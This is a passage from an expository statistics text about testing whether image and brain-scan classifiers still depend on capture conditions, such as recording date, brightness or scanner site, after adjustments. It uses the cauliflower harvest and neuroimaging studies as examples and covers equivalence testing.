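The choice of heat map mattered. Kierdorf and Roscher also tried a method that covers small patches of the picture and records how the score changes. With this method, every cluster had an error rate of about 10 to 30 percent, except one with a single test picture, so swapping predictions would have made the model worse. They judged a third method, LIME, unsuitable because its maps did not pick out meaningful parts of the plant.

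None of these steps involves the recording date. Kierdorf and Roscher wanted to improve accuracy and warn farmers about unreliable predictions, not to reduce reliance on capture conditions, so any reduction the rule achieved would be a side effect.

### Eight features and three models

Penzel and colleagues tested the base model, the adjusted model and a ResNet18 trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They used the three tests described in the previous section, with a threshold of 0.01. Because they had fewer than 500 test pictures, they calculated the p-values of the randomized conditional correlation test by shuffling instead of using its formula.

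| Feature | Base model | Adjusted model | ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording date | used | not used | not used |
| Average brightness | used | used | not used |
| Plot | not used | not used | not used |
| Column within the plot | not used | not used | not used |
| Row within the plot | not used | not used | not used |
| Head diameter | used | used | not used |
| Plant diameter | not used | not used | not used |
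| Amount of weeds | not used | not used | not used |

"Used" here means relevant, given the true label. Penzel and colleagues don't report p-values for the individual tests or how strong each dependence was. The date may have been just below the threshold for the base model and just above it for the adjusted one, or the difference may have been large.

The negative results are not equally strong. Farm staff know which plot and row each plant is in, but nobody measured the weeds. Instead, software divided each picture into about 250 patches and sorted them by colour into cauliflower, weeds and ground. Penzel and colleagues found that the software made mistakes when the lighting varied. Such mistakes make a real dependence harder to detect.

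They included the ImageNet model to check that the other two had learned to use these features from the cauliflower pictures. It gave plants almost the same score on every date. However, they don't explain how a network trained to recognise everyday objects produces a harvest-readiness score. If its final layer was new and untrained, the result shows little about what the rest of the network had already learned.

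The result for brightness makes the result for the date hard to accept at face value. Penzel and colleagues measured brightness as the average grey value of a picture's pixels and estimated its mutual information with the date at about 0.763. The estimate uses natural logarithms, so identifying one of four equally common dates would take ln 4, or about 1.386. Brightness alone therefore provides at least 55 percent of the information needed to identify a picture's flight. Penzel and colleagues suggest that the weather explains the connection. The camera may also have contributed, because Kierdorf and colleagues fixed its shutter speed and sensitivity but let the aperture vary.

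If scores depend on brightness among plants with the same label, and brightness differs strongly between dates, the scores should normally differ between dates too. They might not if the model responds only to differences in brightness within a single flight, or if something else about the later flights offsets the effect of the light. But the simplest explanation is that the adjusted model's scores still depend on the date, too weakly for the tests to detect with 194 pictures. Penzel and colleagues suggest something similar when they attribute the result to the signal-to-noise ratio of the date.

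The encouraging result for head diameter is open to a similar doubt. Both models depend on head diameter, and Penzel and colleagues conclude that the network has learned to infer the size of a head it cannot see. This may be right, since the leaves could give some indication of head size. But heads grow between flights, even among plants that stay Not ready throughout. A model that used only the light could therefore give higher scores to plants with larger heads, because more of them appear in the later, sunnier pictures. Ruling this out would require comparing plants with different head sizes from the same flight.

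### Scores plotted separately for each true class

To see the direction of each dependence, Penzel and colleagues plotted the scores against the date, the brightness and the head diameter, with separate plots for Ready and Not ready plants. For the date, the plots give the average score of each flight and the standard deviation around it. For brightness and head diameter, which vary continuously, a window slides along the axis and the plots give the same figures for the pictures inside it. In symbols, they estimate

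m_y(z) = E[f(X) | Z = z, Y = y]

which is the average score of pictures that have label y and feature value z.

The idea comes from partial dependence plots, which analysts often use for models with tables of numbers as input. In those, the analyst sets one input to z for every example, leaves the other inputs unchanged, and averages the new predictions:

PD(z) = (1/n) Σ_i f(z, other inputs of example i)

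This shows how the model responds when one input changes. Penzel and colleagues could not do the same because the date is not an input they could change in a photograph, so they grouped the unaltered pictures by date. They write that the result is "not a causal counterfactual explanation". Because the plants grow over time, the plots would rise with the date even for a model that judged only head size.

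The plots by date show that, within both classes, the base model tends to give plants higher scores on later dates. The adjusted model does too, but the trends are weaker. Penzel and colleagues describe this difference but don't give slopes or test whether chance could explain it. The standard deviations in the plots don't show whether it could, because they measure the spread of individual scores, not the uncertainty of the averages.

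Brightness made little difference to the scores of Ready plants. Among Not ready plants, both models gave clearly higher scores when average brightness exceeded about 70, though the rise was smaller for the adjusted model. Penzel and colleagues suspect that the weather in the training data biased the models. This rise is the most worrying pattern in the plots because it would lead a farmer to pick unripe cauliflowers in sunny weather. Growth could also contribute to the rise if the brighter pictures came from later flights.

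The two models responded similarly to head diameter. Scores of Not ready plants rose with head size, as they should. Among Ready plants, the main pattern was that scores varied more for larger heads, which Penzel and colleagues attribute to a shortage of Ready plants with small heads.

Because the field team measured the heads, Penzel and colleagues could have compared scores across dates among Not ready plants with heads of similar size. They could also have paired pictures of the same plant from 23 and 25 August, since it had grown for only two days between them but the light may have changed. They did neither, so their plots can't separate a response to the weather from a proper response to growth.

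### How a swap affects reliance on light

The base and adjusted models share one network, so the swap accounts for the entire difference between their results. Suppose that brightening a picture of a Not ready plant, with nothing else altered, changes the base model's decision from Not ready to Ready. If the picture stays in the same cluster, the adjusted model's decision also changes, from Ready to Not ready in the bad cluster and from Not ready to Ready in any other. The adjusted model is therefore exactly as sensitive to light as the base model for pictures that stay in their cluster.

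The adjustment can affect this sensitivity only when the brightening moves a picture into or out of the bad cluster. If the base model's decision also changes, the two changes cancel and the adjusted decision stays the same. If the base model's decision does not change, the adjusted decision does, and the adjustment has created a new response to light. Neither group of researchers measured how often either happens. The heat maps come from a network that seems to respond to light, so light may affect the clusters too.

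The swap can, however, change dependence within a true class. If the base model wrongly called many unripe plants ready on bright days, and the swap corrected most of those errors, the scores of unripe plants would become more alike across dates. But correcting errors tends to have this effect even when the errors are unrelated to the light. A count of the swapped pictures by date and true label would show where the corrections fell, but neither Kierdorf and Roscher nor Penzel and colleagues report one.

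Penzel and colleagues also don't explain how they turned a swapped class into a score for the adjusted model. Kierdorf and Roscher swap classes, but Penzel and colleagues plot scores between 0 and 1. The obvious way is to replace a score s with 1 − s, which reverses any trend among the swapped pictures. Suppose the base model gives one unripe plant 0.6 in a dull picture and another 0.9 in a bright one. After the swap they have 0.4 and 0.1, so the bright picture now has the lower score.

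Among the pictures that the rule doesn't change, brighter ones still get higher scores. The opposite trends partly cancel in the average, so the plot becomes flatter even though each score responds to light as much as before. If Penzel and colleagues instead gave swapped pictures a score of exactly 0 or 1, the plots would change, and the tests might give different results. It's hard to tell how much of the weaker trend is due to the conversion without knowing which method they used.

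### Evidence from other dates and later work

Both studies evaluate the models on the same four flights that supplied the training pictures, so they provide no evidence that the adjusted model would stay accurate if ripe plants appeared in dull light and unripe ones in sunshine. The other field in the original dataset would be a demanding test. The farm planted it in late July 2020 with a different variety and harvested it in the autumn. The drone also flew lower there, so each pixel covers about half the width on the ground. If the model did badly on this field, light would be only one of several possible reasons.

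Farag, Kierdorf and Roscher (2023), in *Inductive Conformal Prediction for Harvest-Readiness Classification of Cauliflower Plants*, trained a different network on the same pictures and reached a test accuracy of 66.5 percent. In three test pictures, they covered the centre of the plant, where the head is, with a black box. The scores moved towards Not ready each time, and in one case the probability of Ready fell from 37 percent to 0.5 percent. Farag and colleagues conclude that the head is important for the decision. That may be right, but a black box also makes the picture darker on average. If their network resembles the one Penzel and colleagues tested, the darkening alone might have lowered the probability of Ready. A box with the same average brightness as the leaves would have been a better test.

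Farag and colleagues also used conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels that should include the true one at a chosen rate, here 80 percent. They randomly divided the pictures into calibration and test sets 1,000 times, and the label sets included the true label 80.6 percent of the time on average. This is close to the chosen rate, but the guarantee requires new pictures to come from the same distribution as the old ones, and random divisions can't show whether the rate would hold on a fifth date.

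*Interpretable Machine Learning for Image-based Harvest-readiness Prediction of Cauliflower*, a dissertation by Kierdorf (2025), replaced single pictures with series that follow a plant through the season. To find out which days are worth a flight, it used a method called GroupSHAP to estimate how much each recording day contributes to the predictions. The series improved accuracy, and dropping some of the days improved it further. A day may contribute a lot because it shows an informative stage of growth or because its light happens to correlate with the label, and the size of its contribution doesn't distinguish the two.

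Since the original studies, the home page of the University of Bonn's *GrowliFlower* dataset has added pictures of a third field, but only multispectral ones, which record several bands of light, including some that people can't see. Multispectral pictures of the second field have pixels 2.5 cm wide, compared with 3.1 mm for the ordinary photographs, so a plant that is 256 pixels across in a photograph would be only about 32 pixels across. The existing model could not use such pictures without major changes.

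Researchers could still use the original pictures to answer some of the open questions. Voxel51's *Dataset Card for GrowliFlower* describes a repackaged version in which each picture of a reference plant comes with its date, the plant's identity and harvest window, and any measurement of its head. Researchers could count the ready plants on each date, or train a model on three of the flights and test it on the fourth. Testing on the 3 September flight would be of limited use if it contains only ready plants, because the test could not show whether the model calls unripe plants ready.

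However, anyone repeating the brightness tests should use the original orthophotos, because Voxel51 stretched the contrast of each orthophoto separately before cutting out the plants. Since each orthophoto comes from a single flight, this probably removes some of the brightness differences between dates that the tests are meant to examine.

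## Brain scans before and after correction for acquisition date

Brain scan collections include hundreds or thousands of people, so conditional independence tests can detect weaker dependence in them than in the small cauliflower study. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, trained a model on one such collection to predict intelligence scores and found that its predictions depended on the date of the scan. This dependence was no longer detectable after either of two standard corrections.

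Spisak used the partial confounder test to compare the models. It has the same null hypothesis as the tests on image models, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, but it also works when the target Y is a number, such as an intelligence score.

### Shuffling dates when the target is a number

When the target has many possible values, too few cases share each value to shuffle the dates among them. Shuffling the dates across all cases instead can produce wrong p-values, as *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (2026) points out.

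Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, solved this problem by making some shuffles more likely than others. Spisak adapted their method to models that are already trained. The first step is to estimate q(z | y), the probability of date z given target y. For a numerical condition, Spisak fits a smooth curve that gives the expected date for each target value, and assumes normal scatter around it. For categories such as scanning centres, a logistic regression estimates the probability of each one. The software then repeatedly pairs up cases at random and decides whether to swap their dates. The odds of swapping cases i and j are

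q(z_j | y_i) · q(z_i | y_j) / [ q(z_i | y_i) · q(z_j | y_j) ]

Suppose people who score 90 were scanned in month 10 on average, and people who score 110 in month 14, with a standard deviation of four months in each group. One person with a score of 90 was scanned in month 8, and one with a score of 110 in month 16. Swapping their dates would put each of them 1.5 standard deviations from the expected date for their score, instead of 0.5. The odds of a swap are e⁻², or about 0.14, so the software swaps their dates about 12 percent of the time. For two people with the same score, the odds are even. After many rounds the dates are well mixed, but late dates still tend to go with high scores.

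The test then calculates R² (the share of variance in common) between the model's predictions and each shuffled copy of the dates. The p-value is the proportion of shuffled copies whose R² is at least as large as the R² for the real dates.

mlconfound's *Quickstart*, a guide to Spisak's software, applies the test to a simulated model that ignores the condition. R² is 0.187 between condition and target, and 0.211 between prediction and target. Multiplying the two gives 0.039, which is roughly the link between condition and prediction that the target alone would produce. The shuffled copies agree, with a median of 0.040 and 90 percent of values between 0.024 and 0.059. The real value is 0.032, so p is 0.76. In a second simulation the model uses the condition slightly. The real value is then 0.068, just above the expected range of 0.027 to 0.065, and p is 0.027.

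The method makes no assumption about how the predictions are distributed, which is useful because the outputs of trained models are often irregular. It depends on a good estimate of q. Berrett and colleagues prove that the size of the error in this estimate limits how far the false alarm rate can rise. In Spisak's simulations, the rate stayed close to the intended 5 percent except when the distributions were extremely skewed. Partial rank correlation, a common alternative, produced too many false alarms even with slight departures from normal distributions or straight-line relationships.

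Using R² is a weakness, though, because it measures only straight-line relationships for numerical conditions and only differences between averages for categories. The test therefore misses changes in spread. Other statistics would work with the same shuffling, but the software uses R².

### The full confounder test

Spisak also defines a full confounder test, which swaps the roles of the target and the condition. Its null hypothesis is f(X) ⊥ Y | Z, meaning that once the condition is known, the prediction carries no further information about the target. If so, the condition accounts for all of the model's success. The test shuffles the targets while preserving their link with the condition.

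A low p-value here is only modestly encouraging, because with enough data even a model that owes most of its accuracy to the recording date would get one. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning* (2018) had earlier proposed a related method for finding out whether an algorithm has learned any signal of disease in the presence of a confounder. The partial test is the relevant one for judging whether an adjustment has reduced reliance on the recording date.

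### How much dependence the partial test can detect

Spisak simulated models with known amounts of dependence on a condition and counted how often the partial test detected that dependence at the 5 percent level. The ranges cover different strengths of the links between target, condition and prediction.

| Number of cases | Share of prediction variance due to the condition | Detected |
|---|---|---|
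| 1,000 | about 4% | 94–100% |
| 500 | about 4% | 84–100% |
| 100 | about 4% | 17–54% |
| 100 | about 12% | 75–98% |
| 50 | about 12% | 38–84% |

The figures for 4 percent with 100 cases and for 50 cases come from the results grid in an earlier version of the study, *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (Spisak, 2021). The text of both versions gives at least 50 percent for the last row, but some settings in the grid are below that.

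The conditions in these simulations were numeric or had two categories. A date split into a dozen batches would probably be somewhat harder to detect, because chance differences between many small groups can hide a real one.

### Two ways to correct the scans

Both corrections change the features the model receives. In feature regression, the analyst predicts each feature from the condition and keeps only the residual. When the condition is a set of batches, this means subtracting each batch's average from the feature, so the corrected feature has the same average in every batch.

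ComBat also evens out the spread. Biologists first used it for measurements of gene activity. If x is the value of a feature in batch b, a is the feature's overall average, γ_b is the batch's shift and δ_b is its relative spread, the corrected value is

x′ = a + (x − a − γ_b) / δ_b

ComBat estimates the shifts and spreads for many features together and pulls extreme estimates towards what is typical of the batch. This makes the correction more stable in small batches, but it may leave part of a real batch difference uncorrected. The neuroimaging group PennLINC says such methods aim to remove technical differences while preserving biological signal such as age, sex and diagnosis. However, ComBat needs a variable's values to protect it, and the target's values are unknown for the people whose target the model is supposed to predict.

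### Predicting intelligence

Spisak used data from 999 of the about 1,200 healthy people scanned by the Human Connectome Project over several years. A linear model predicted each person's score on a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from how strongly activity in 100 brain regions was connected while the person rested in the scanner. Each person's prediction came from a model trained on other people. Spisak tested whether the predictions depended on age or on the acquisition batch, which marks the phase of the project in which the scan took place.

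| Condition | Correction | R², condition and prediction | p, partial test | R², prediction and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | none | 0.071 | < 0.0001 | 0.095 |
| Batch | feature regression | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.114 |
| Batch | ComBat | 0.013 | 0.65 | 0.122 |
| Age | none | 0.034 | < 0.0001 | 0.095 |
| Age | feature regression | 0.0 | 0.95 | 0.118 |
| Age | ComBat | 0.005 | 0.16 | 0.121 |

The real intelligence scores also differed between batches, with an R² of 0.032. Spisak suggests that recruitment may have changed as the project became better known. But the uncorrected predictions were more than twice as closely related to batch as the real scores were, even though they were only loosely related to those scores. Differences in intelligence between batches can't explain this, so the model must have used something else in the scans that changed over the course of the project, such as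 the equipment or other characteristics of the participants. People scanned in later batches received higher predictions.

After ComBat correction, predictions were still linked to age in a plain test (p = 0.048), but the partial test found no evidence that they depended on age beyond what the link between age and intelligence would produce.

Spisak concludes that any remaining bias is probably negligible, given the test's power with 999 people. The simulations support this for effects of 4 percent or more, but the test could have missed weaker ones.

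### What a p-value of 1.0 means

A p-value of 1.0 means that practically every shuffled copy of the batches had a stronger link with the predictions than the real batches did. If the predictions were independent of the batch given the score, p would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a value this close to 1 would be as rare as one equally close to 0. The result is therefore evidence that the predictions and the batch are not conditionally independent, because the link between them is weaker than chance would normally produce. It doesn't show that the confounding is gone.

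A model that ignored the batch would have an R² of about 0.016. Chance differences between batches typically produce about 0.012 of this, since 40 percent of ordinary shuffles after ComBat gave an R² of 0.013 or more. The link between batch and intelligence should add about 0.032 × 0.114, or 0.004. ComBat's R² of 0.013 is close to the total, while feature regression's 0.0 is far below it.

The way feature regression works probably explains this result. If the corrected features have the same average in every batch, so do the predictions of any linear model that uses them. This holds only for the people whose data the analyst used to fit the regression. Fitting it to the training participants alone would have left chance differences between batches among the test participants, so an R² of 0.0 suggests that the correction used the test participants' own scans. Spisak writes that the correction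 took place inside the cross-validation loop, which is consistent with fitting it separately to the training and test participants. If this conjecture is right, the p-value of 1.0 follows from the arithmetic of the correction and is not a separate finding about the model. The correction would also be impossible for a single new patient, because it needs the average of a group from the same batch.

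A p-value of 1.0 can also occur when the software never swaps anything, because every copy is then identical to the original and counts as "at least as large". This probably happens in a toy example in mlconfound's *Documentation*, which has six cases and a p-value of 1.0 even though R² between condition and prediction is about 0.18. The fitted curve probably passes too close to the six points for any swaps to occur. This can't have happened with the intelligence data, where batch and score were only loosely related.

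### Removing more than the confounding

Because intelligence differed between batches, making the average predictions equal removes some legitimate signal. Suppose the average score is 98 in an early batch and 102 in a late one, and a model that ignores the batch predicts a value one tenth of the way from 100 to each person's score. Its average predictions are 99.8 and 100.2. Feature regression moves both averages to 100. Before this correction, anyone who scored 100 got a prediction of 100. Now, because of the date, that person gets 100.2 in the early batch and 99.8 in the late one.

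This effect is small in the intelligence data because the legitimate link accounts for only about 0.4 percent of the variance in the predictions. It would matter far more in the cauliflower field, where ripeness changes greatly between flights.

The partial test detects overcorrection only when it is severe. As a correction gets stronger, R² falls to zero and then rises again as the link reverses. The test detects a problem at either extreme but not at zero, even though R² should be somewhat above zero whenever condition and target are related. The software also returns the expected range of R², and a value below that range is a sign of overcorrection that isn't visible in the p-value.

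The improvement in accuracy is only partly reassuring. Both corrections removed a clue that was valid for the test participants, who came from the same batches as the training participants, yet the models predicted better than before. Presumably the corrections also removed enough irrelevant variation to make up for the lost clue, but they may have removed useful information too.

In *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, Sinha and Raamana (2025) object to routinely regressing out every variable that might be a confounder. They recommend measuring how much bias a set of variables causes before deciding whether to correct for them.

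### Diagnosing autism at many centres

Spisak's other example uses ABIDE, a collection of brain scans from many imaging centres. The task was to distinguish 402 people with autism from 464 without it, and the capture conditions were the imaging centre and how much each person moved in the scanner.

| Condition | Correction | R², condition and prediction | p, partial test | R², prediction and diagnosis |
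|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | none | 0.169 | < 0.0001 | 0.126 |
| Centre | feature regression | 0.004 | 1.0 | 0.179 |
| Centre | ComBat | 0.050 | 0.009 | 0.170 |
| Head motion | none | 0.111 | < 0.0001 | 0.126 |
| Head motion | feature regression | 0.002 | 0.51 | 0.098 |
| Head motion | ComBat | 0.002 | 0.59 | 0.111 |

ComBat greatly weakened the link with the centre but did not eliminate it. Spisak recommends trying another correction in such cases, such as feature regression, which left no detectable centre bias. But the p-value for feature regression is again 1.0, and the R² is lower than in nearly all the random shuffles, so the correction may again have used the test participants' own scans. If so, the comparison may reflect how Spisak applied the two methods more than which one is better.

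The 2021 version strengthens this doubt. Its results are the same for the uncorrected models and ComBat but different for feature regression. There, Spisak found p-values of 0.73 for batch in the intelligence data and 0.04 for centre in the autism data, so feature regression had not fully removed the centre bias. Spisak probably changed how the regression was done, and this changed the conclusion about feature regression.

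In the earlier analysis of head motion, feature regression raised R² between motion and prediction from 0.111 to 0.359 and reversed the relationship, so the model now predicted a lower likelihood of autism for people who moved more. The AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.59. The partial test detected the new bias (p < 0.0001), and the full test could not rule out that motion explained all of the model's remaining performance (p = 0.1). Spisak argued that the correction had removed real signal because motion is related to autism in many ways.

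Fitting the regression to all participants before dividing them into training and test groups could also cause a reversal. Each corrected feature then has no correlation with motion across the whole dataset, so if it has a slightly positive correlation in the training group, it must have a negative one in the test group. A model that learns the positive correlation makes the opposite error on the test participants. The reversal does not appear in the 2022 version.

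Even there, correcting for motion lowered the AUC slightly, from 0.71 to 0.69 with feature regression and to 0.70 with ComBat. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from motion artefacts and some from real differences in the brain, and the partial test can't separate them. *Benchmarking Synolitic Graphs for Autism Classification from Multisite Resting-State fMRI* reports a similarly small loss. Regressing out age, sex and motion lowered one model's balanced accuracy, which gives both diagnoses equal weight, from 67.9 to 66.9 percent.

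A single regression for all sites can also leave bias in the corrected scans. *Learning beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks* (2026) proves this for cases where a variable such as motion affects the scans differently at different sites and the two diagnostic groups differ in that variable within sites. The regression then subtracts too much at some sites and too little at others. Fitting it separately at each site solves the problem for known sites, but the correction at a new site has to rely on estimates from other sites.

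### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Kotikalapudi, Kincses and colleagues, including Spisak, applied both tests to models that predict traits from the brain's wiring in *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models* (2025). They tested whether the predictions depended on the volume inside the skull, and found that most depended on it partly and none entirely. They describe these results as initial.

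In a larger study, *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features*, Raimondo, Bi and colleagues (2026) used scans of 28,088 people to predict seven sleep characteristics, such as insomnia and snoring. The partial test indicated that the best models depended on age and sex for every characteristic except being a morning or evening person. For every model, the full test rejected the hypothesis that age and sex explained everything (p ≤ 0.001). Yet models that received only age and sex did about as well as the brain models for most of the characteristics, and better for two. With so many people, the full test can detect a contribution from the brain scans too small to be useful, and the partial test can detect a dependence on age or sex too small to matter.

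## When a vanished test result does not show reduced reliance

In both the cauliflower study and the brain-scan study of intelligence, dependence on the recording date was significant before an adjustment but not after it, and the researchers concluded that the bias had shrunk. They may be right, but the change in significance doesn't establish it, because a p-value also depends on how often the model makes mistakes, how many pictures are in the test set, and what else differs between dates.

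### Fewer errors make a dependence harder to detect

In an invented test set of 100 unripe plants, half were photographed early and half late. The base model misclassifies 10 of the early plants and 25 of the late ones as ready. An adjustment corrects 80 percent of the errors in each group.

| | Base model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on early plants | 10 of 50 (20%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
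| Errors on late plants | 25 of 50 (50%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Difference | 30 points | 6 points |
| Ratio | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| p, test of two proportions | 0.002 | 0.24 |

The dependence on date was clearly significant before the adjustment and no longer is, although the adjustment took no account of the date. When errors are rare, chance can easily produce 2 errors on one date and 5 on the other. An 80 percent chance of detecting the original difference at the 5 percent level requires about 36 pictures per date, and the same chance of detecting the remaining difference requires about 280.

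In one sense that would matter to a farmer, reliance did fall. If all the unripe plants appeared in late pictures instead of early ones, the base model's error rate would rise by 30 points and the adjusted model's by only 6. For unripe plants, the information that the model's decision carries about the date fell from 0.073 to 0.010 bits.

But an unripe plant is still 2.5 times as likely to be misjudged if it was photographed on the later date. The model makes fewer mistakes, but nothing suggests that it has learned to ignore the light. If a new variety of cauliflower made errors five times as common on both dates, the 30-point difference would return. Neither the difference nor the ratio is the only correct measure of reliance, so researchers should choose one in advance and publish the error rates so that readers can calculate the other.

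Comparing an adjustment with random corrections can show whether it did more than improve accuracy. Here the adjustment corrected 28 of 35 errors. Correcting 28 at random would leave seven, on average two early and five late. Suppose a different adjustment left four early errors and three late ones. Errors would no longer seem linked to the date, but random corrections would leave three or fewer late errors about 8 percent of the time. This comparison works only if the adjustment creates few new errors.

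A dependence can also disappear because the model gets worse. If coin flips replaced half of the base model's decisions, its expected error rates on unripe plants would be 35 percent for early pictures and 50 percent for late ones. With 50 pictures per date, that difference is not significant either (p about 0.13).

The cauliflower adjustment removed more than half of the test errors, so greater accuracy may partly explain why the result vanished. It's hard to say how much, because the researchers tested the models' scores rather than their yes-or-no decisions.

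### Testing the change itself

Suppose that the base model misjudges 10 of 50 early plants and 20 of 50 late plants, and the adjusted model misjudges 11 and 18. The p-value rises from 0.03 to 0.12, so the result is significant before the adjustment but not after. But the two models may disagree on only three of the 100 pictures.

Much larger changes in p-values can also be due to chance. In *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman considers two identical experiments with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. Most researchers would call the first strong evidence and ignore the second, but the two results are only 1.1 standard errors apart.

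*Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used* (Bland and Altman, 2011) reports a simulation of 10,000 trials in which two groups of 30 improved by the same true amount. In 37.1 percent of the trials, the improvement was significant in one group but not in the other, which could mislead people into thinking the groups improved by different amounts. If each test has a probability P of detecting the improvement, exactly one test is significant with probability 2P(1 − P), which reaches 50 percent when P is one half.

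A model adjustment counts as a success only if the test result is significant before the adjustment and not significant after it. If the two tests were independent, the probability of this outcome would be at most 25 percent. It is lower in practice because tests of two models on the same pictures tend to give the same result. But testing eight features gives eight chances to see a result vanish.

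The mistake is common. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that researchers comparing a treatment's effects in the two sexes tested whether the effects differed only 29 percent of the time. The rest most often compared the separate p-values. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) recommends comparing the two effects directly in a single test.

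To compare two models on one test set, such a test can randomly decide, for each picture, whether to swap the models' outputs, then recalculate how much the difference between dates has changed. In the example with three disagreements, the adjusted model makes one new early error and corrects two late ones, which narrows the difference from 20 to 14 points. Swaps matter only for those three pictures, so there are eight possible outcomes. Only two change the difference by 6 points, one reducing it and the other increasing it. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/8, or 0.25, which is no real evidence of a change.

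A paired bootstrap gives an interval for the size of the change. It resamples the test pictures with replacement, keeping the number for each date and label fixed and pairing both models' outputs for each picture. It calculates the change in the chosen measure, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. In the example where the adjustment corrected 80 percent of the errors, the difference between dates fell by 24 points, with an interval from roughly 7 to 41. That fall is too large to attribute to chance, even though the ratio did not change.

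The standard error of that 24-point fall is 8.7 points when the models' outputs for each picture are kept together, but 10.4 when the models are treated as if they had classified separate sets of pictures. This choice can change a test's result. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) compared two estimates calculated from the same car insurance prices to test whether features used to set those prices stood in for the racial make-up of an area. They flagged none of 34 insurers using the usual formula, which treats the estimates as independent. When they used a formula that included the correlation between the estimates, they found a significant effect for all 34, and for 16 of them the effect also exceeded the minimum size they had set.

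The swapping test assumes that the two models are interchangeable, which isn't true if one is more accurate. As a result, the test is usually too cautious when the adjustment mainly corrects errors. The bootstrap doesn't need this assumption, but it is unreliable when one of the groups has only two or three errors. It also works better for simple measures than for nearest-neighbour estimates of information, because drawing the same picture twice creates artificial neighbours.

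Two other details can spoil the comparison:

- **Several pictures of one plant.** The program should then draw whole plants. Makin and Orban de Xivry give the example of measuring ten people twice and counting 20 observations, which lowers the correlation needed for significance from 0.63 to 0.44.
- **Scores on different scales.** If an adjustment squeezes all scores towards 0.5, the difference between dates shrinks although the model ranks the plants exactly as before. One can instead measure how often a late unripe plant scores higher than an early one, which depends only on the ranking.

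### Showing that the remaining dependence is small

Even after a convincing reduction, a model may still rely a good deal on recording date and other capture conditions, and a non-significant test result doesn't rule this out. Huang and Hooker point out that in price audits, failing to find discrimination is not evidence of compliance.

They recommend equivalence testing, which reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first sets a margin δ, the largest difference that would be tolerable. The null hypothesis is that the true difference Δ is at least that large:

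H₀: |Δ| ≥ δ  against  H₁: |Δ| < δ

Two one-sided tests check whether Δ is below +δ and above −δ. At the 5 percent level, both tests pass when the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −δ and +δ. Huang and Hooker pass a model if the interval lies entirely inside the margins and fail it if the interval lies entirely outside them. Otherwise, they judge the information insufficient.

Suppose the farmer can tolerate a difference of 10 points between early and late error rates. In the example where 80 percent of errors disappeared, the base model's interval is 15 to 45 points, so it fails. The adjusted model's interval is −2 to 14 points, which includes 10, so there isn't enough data to tell whether it passes. With the same error rates of 4 and 10 percent but 400 pictures per date, the interval would be 3 to 9 points and the adjusted model would pass. Its dependence on date would still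 be highly significant in an ordinary test (p about 0.001), but small enough for the farmer to accept.

Passing often takes far more data than detecting a large bias. If the true difference is 6 points and the margin 10, an 80 percent chance of passing requires about 500 pictures per date. Huang and Hooker estimate the necessary sample from a pilot study, using

n ≥ n₀ · s² · (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² / (Δ − δ)²

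where n₀ is the size of the pilot, s its standard error, α the false alarm rate, and 1 − β the desired chance of passing. The z values are 1.645 and 0.84 for 5 and 80 percent. The required number grows rapidly as the true difference approaches the margin.

Researchers should base the margin on how the model will be used, for example on how many unripe heads a farmer can accept cutting, and they must set it before they see the results. Otherwise they could choose a margin that the model passes. Spisak likewise thinks that researchers can set an upper limit on tolerable bias for most applications and use it to calculate the necessary sample size.

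*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, calculates the smallest margin that the data support instead of choosing one. For a positive difference, this margin is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. For the adjusted cauliflower model in the example, it is about 14 points. This is more informative than "not significant", but someone still has to judge whether 14 points is acceptable.

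The same approach works for the claim that a model stays accurate under new conditions. *Suitability Filter* (2025) describes it for comparing a classifier's average performance on two datasets. The null hypothesis is that performance differs by more than the margin, so a model can't pass merely because the set of new pictures is small.

### When the date carries legitimate information

Because cauliflower heads grow even while they are unripe, a model that judged only head size would fail a relevance test for the date. This is an invented example of such a model's errors on unripe plants:

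| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Small heads | 4 of 40 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Large heads | 5 of 10 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| All | 9 of 50 (18%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |

Overall, the error rate is 24 points higher on the late date (p about 0.009). Among plants with heads of the same size, the error rate is identical on both dates. The model makes too many errors on large heads, but it does not rely on the lighting.

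An adjustment could remove this dependence by making the model ignore head size, so a vanished result is reassuring only if the model still responds properly to growth.

The remedy is to include head size D in the condition and test

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, D

so that the test compares only plants with the same label and similar heads. A model that used the light would normally still show a dependence, because the light would differ between dates for heads of the same size.

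Comparing plants with similar head sizes requires more data. In the table, averaging the differences for small and large heads gives a 90 percent interval of about ±17 points, compared with ±15 for the overall difference. If only two early plants had large heads and only two late ones had small heads, the interval would widen to about ±35 points. With no such plants, the comparison would be impossible. Four dates, two labels and five bands of head size make 40 groups, so the 194 test pictures in the cauliflower study would average fewer than five per group. A regression on head size needs less data than separate bands, but it relies on an assumption about how scores change with head size.

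Head size also has to be measured well. Broad bands of head size have the same drawback as broad bins of days until harvest, because late heads within a band are still larger on average. An estimate of head size from the photograph would have the opposite problem if it depended on the light, because conditioning on it could hide the reliance being tested. Hand measurements in the field avoid this second problem.

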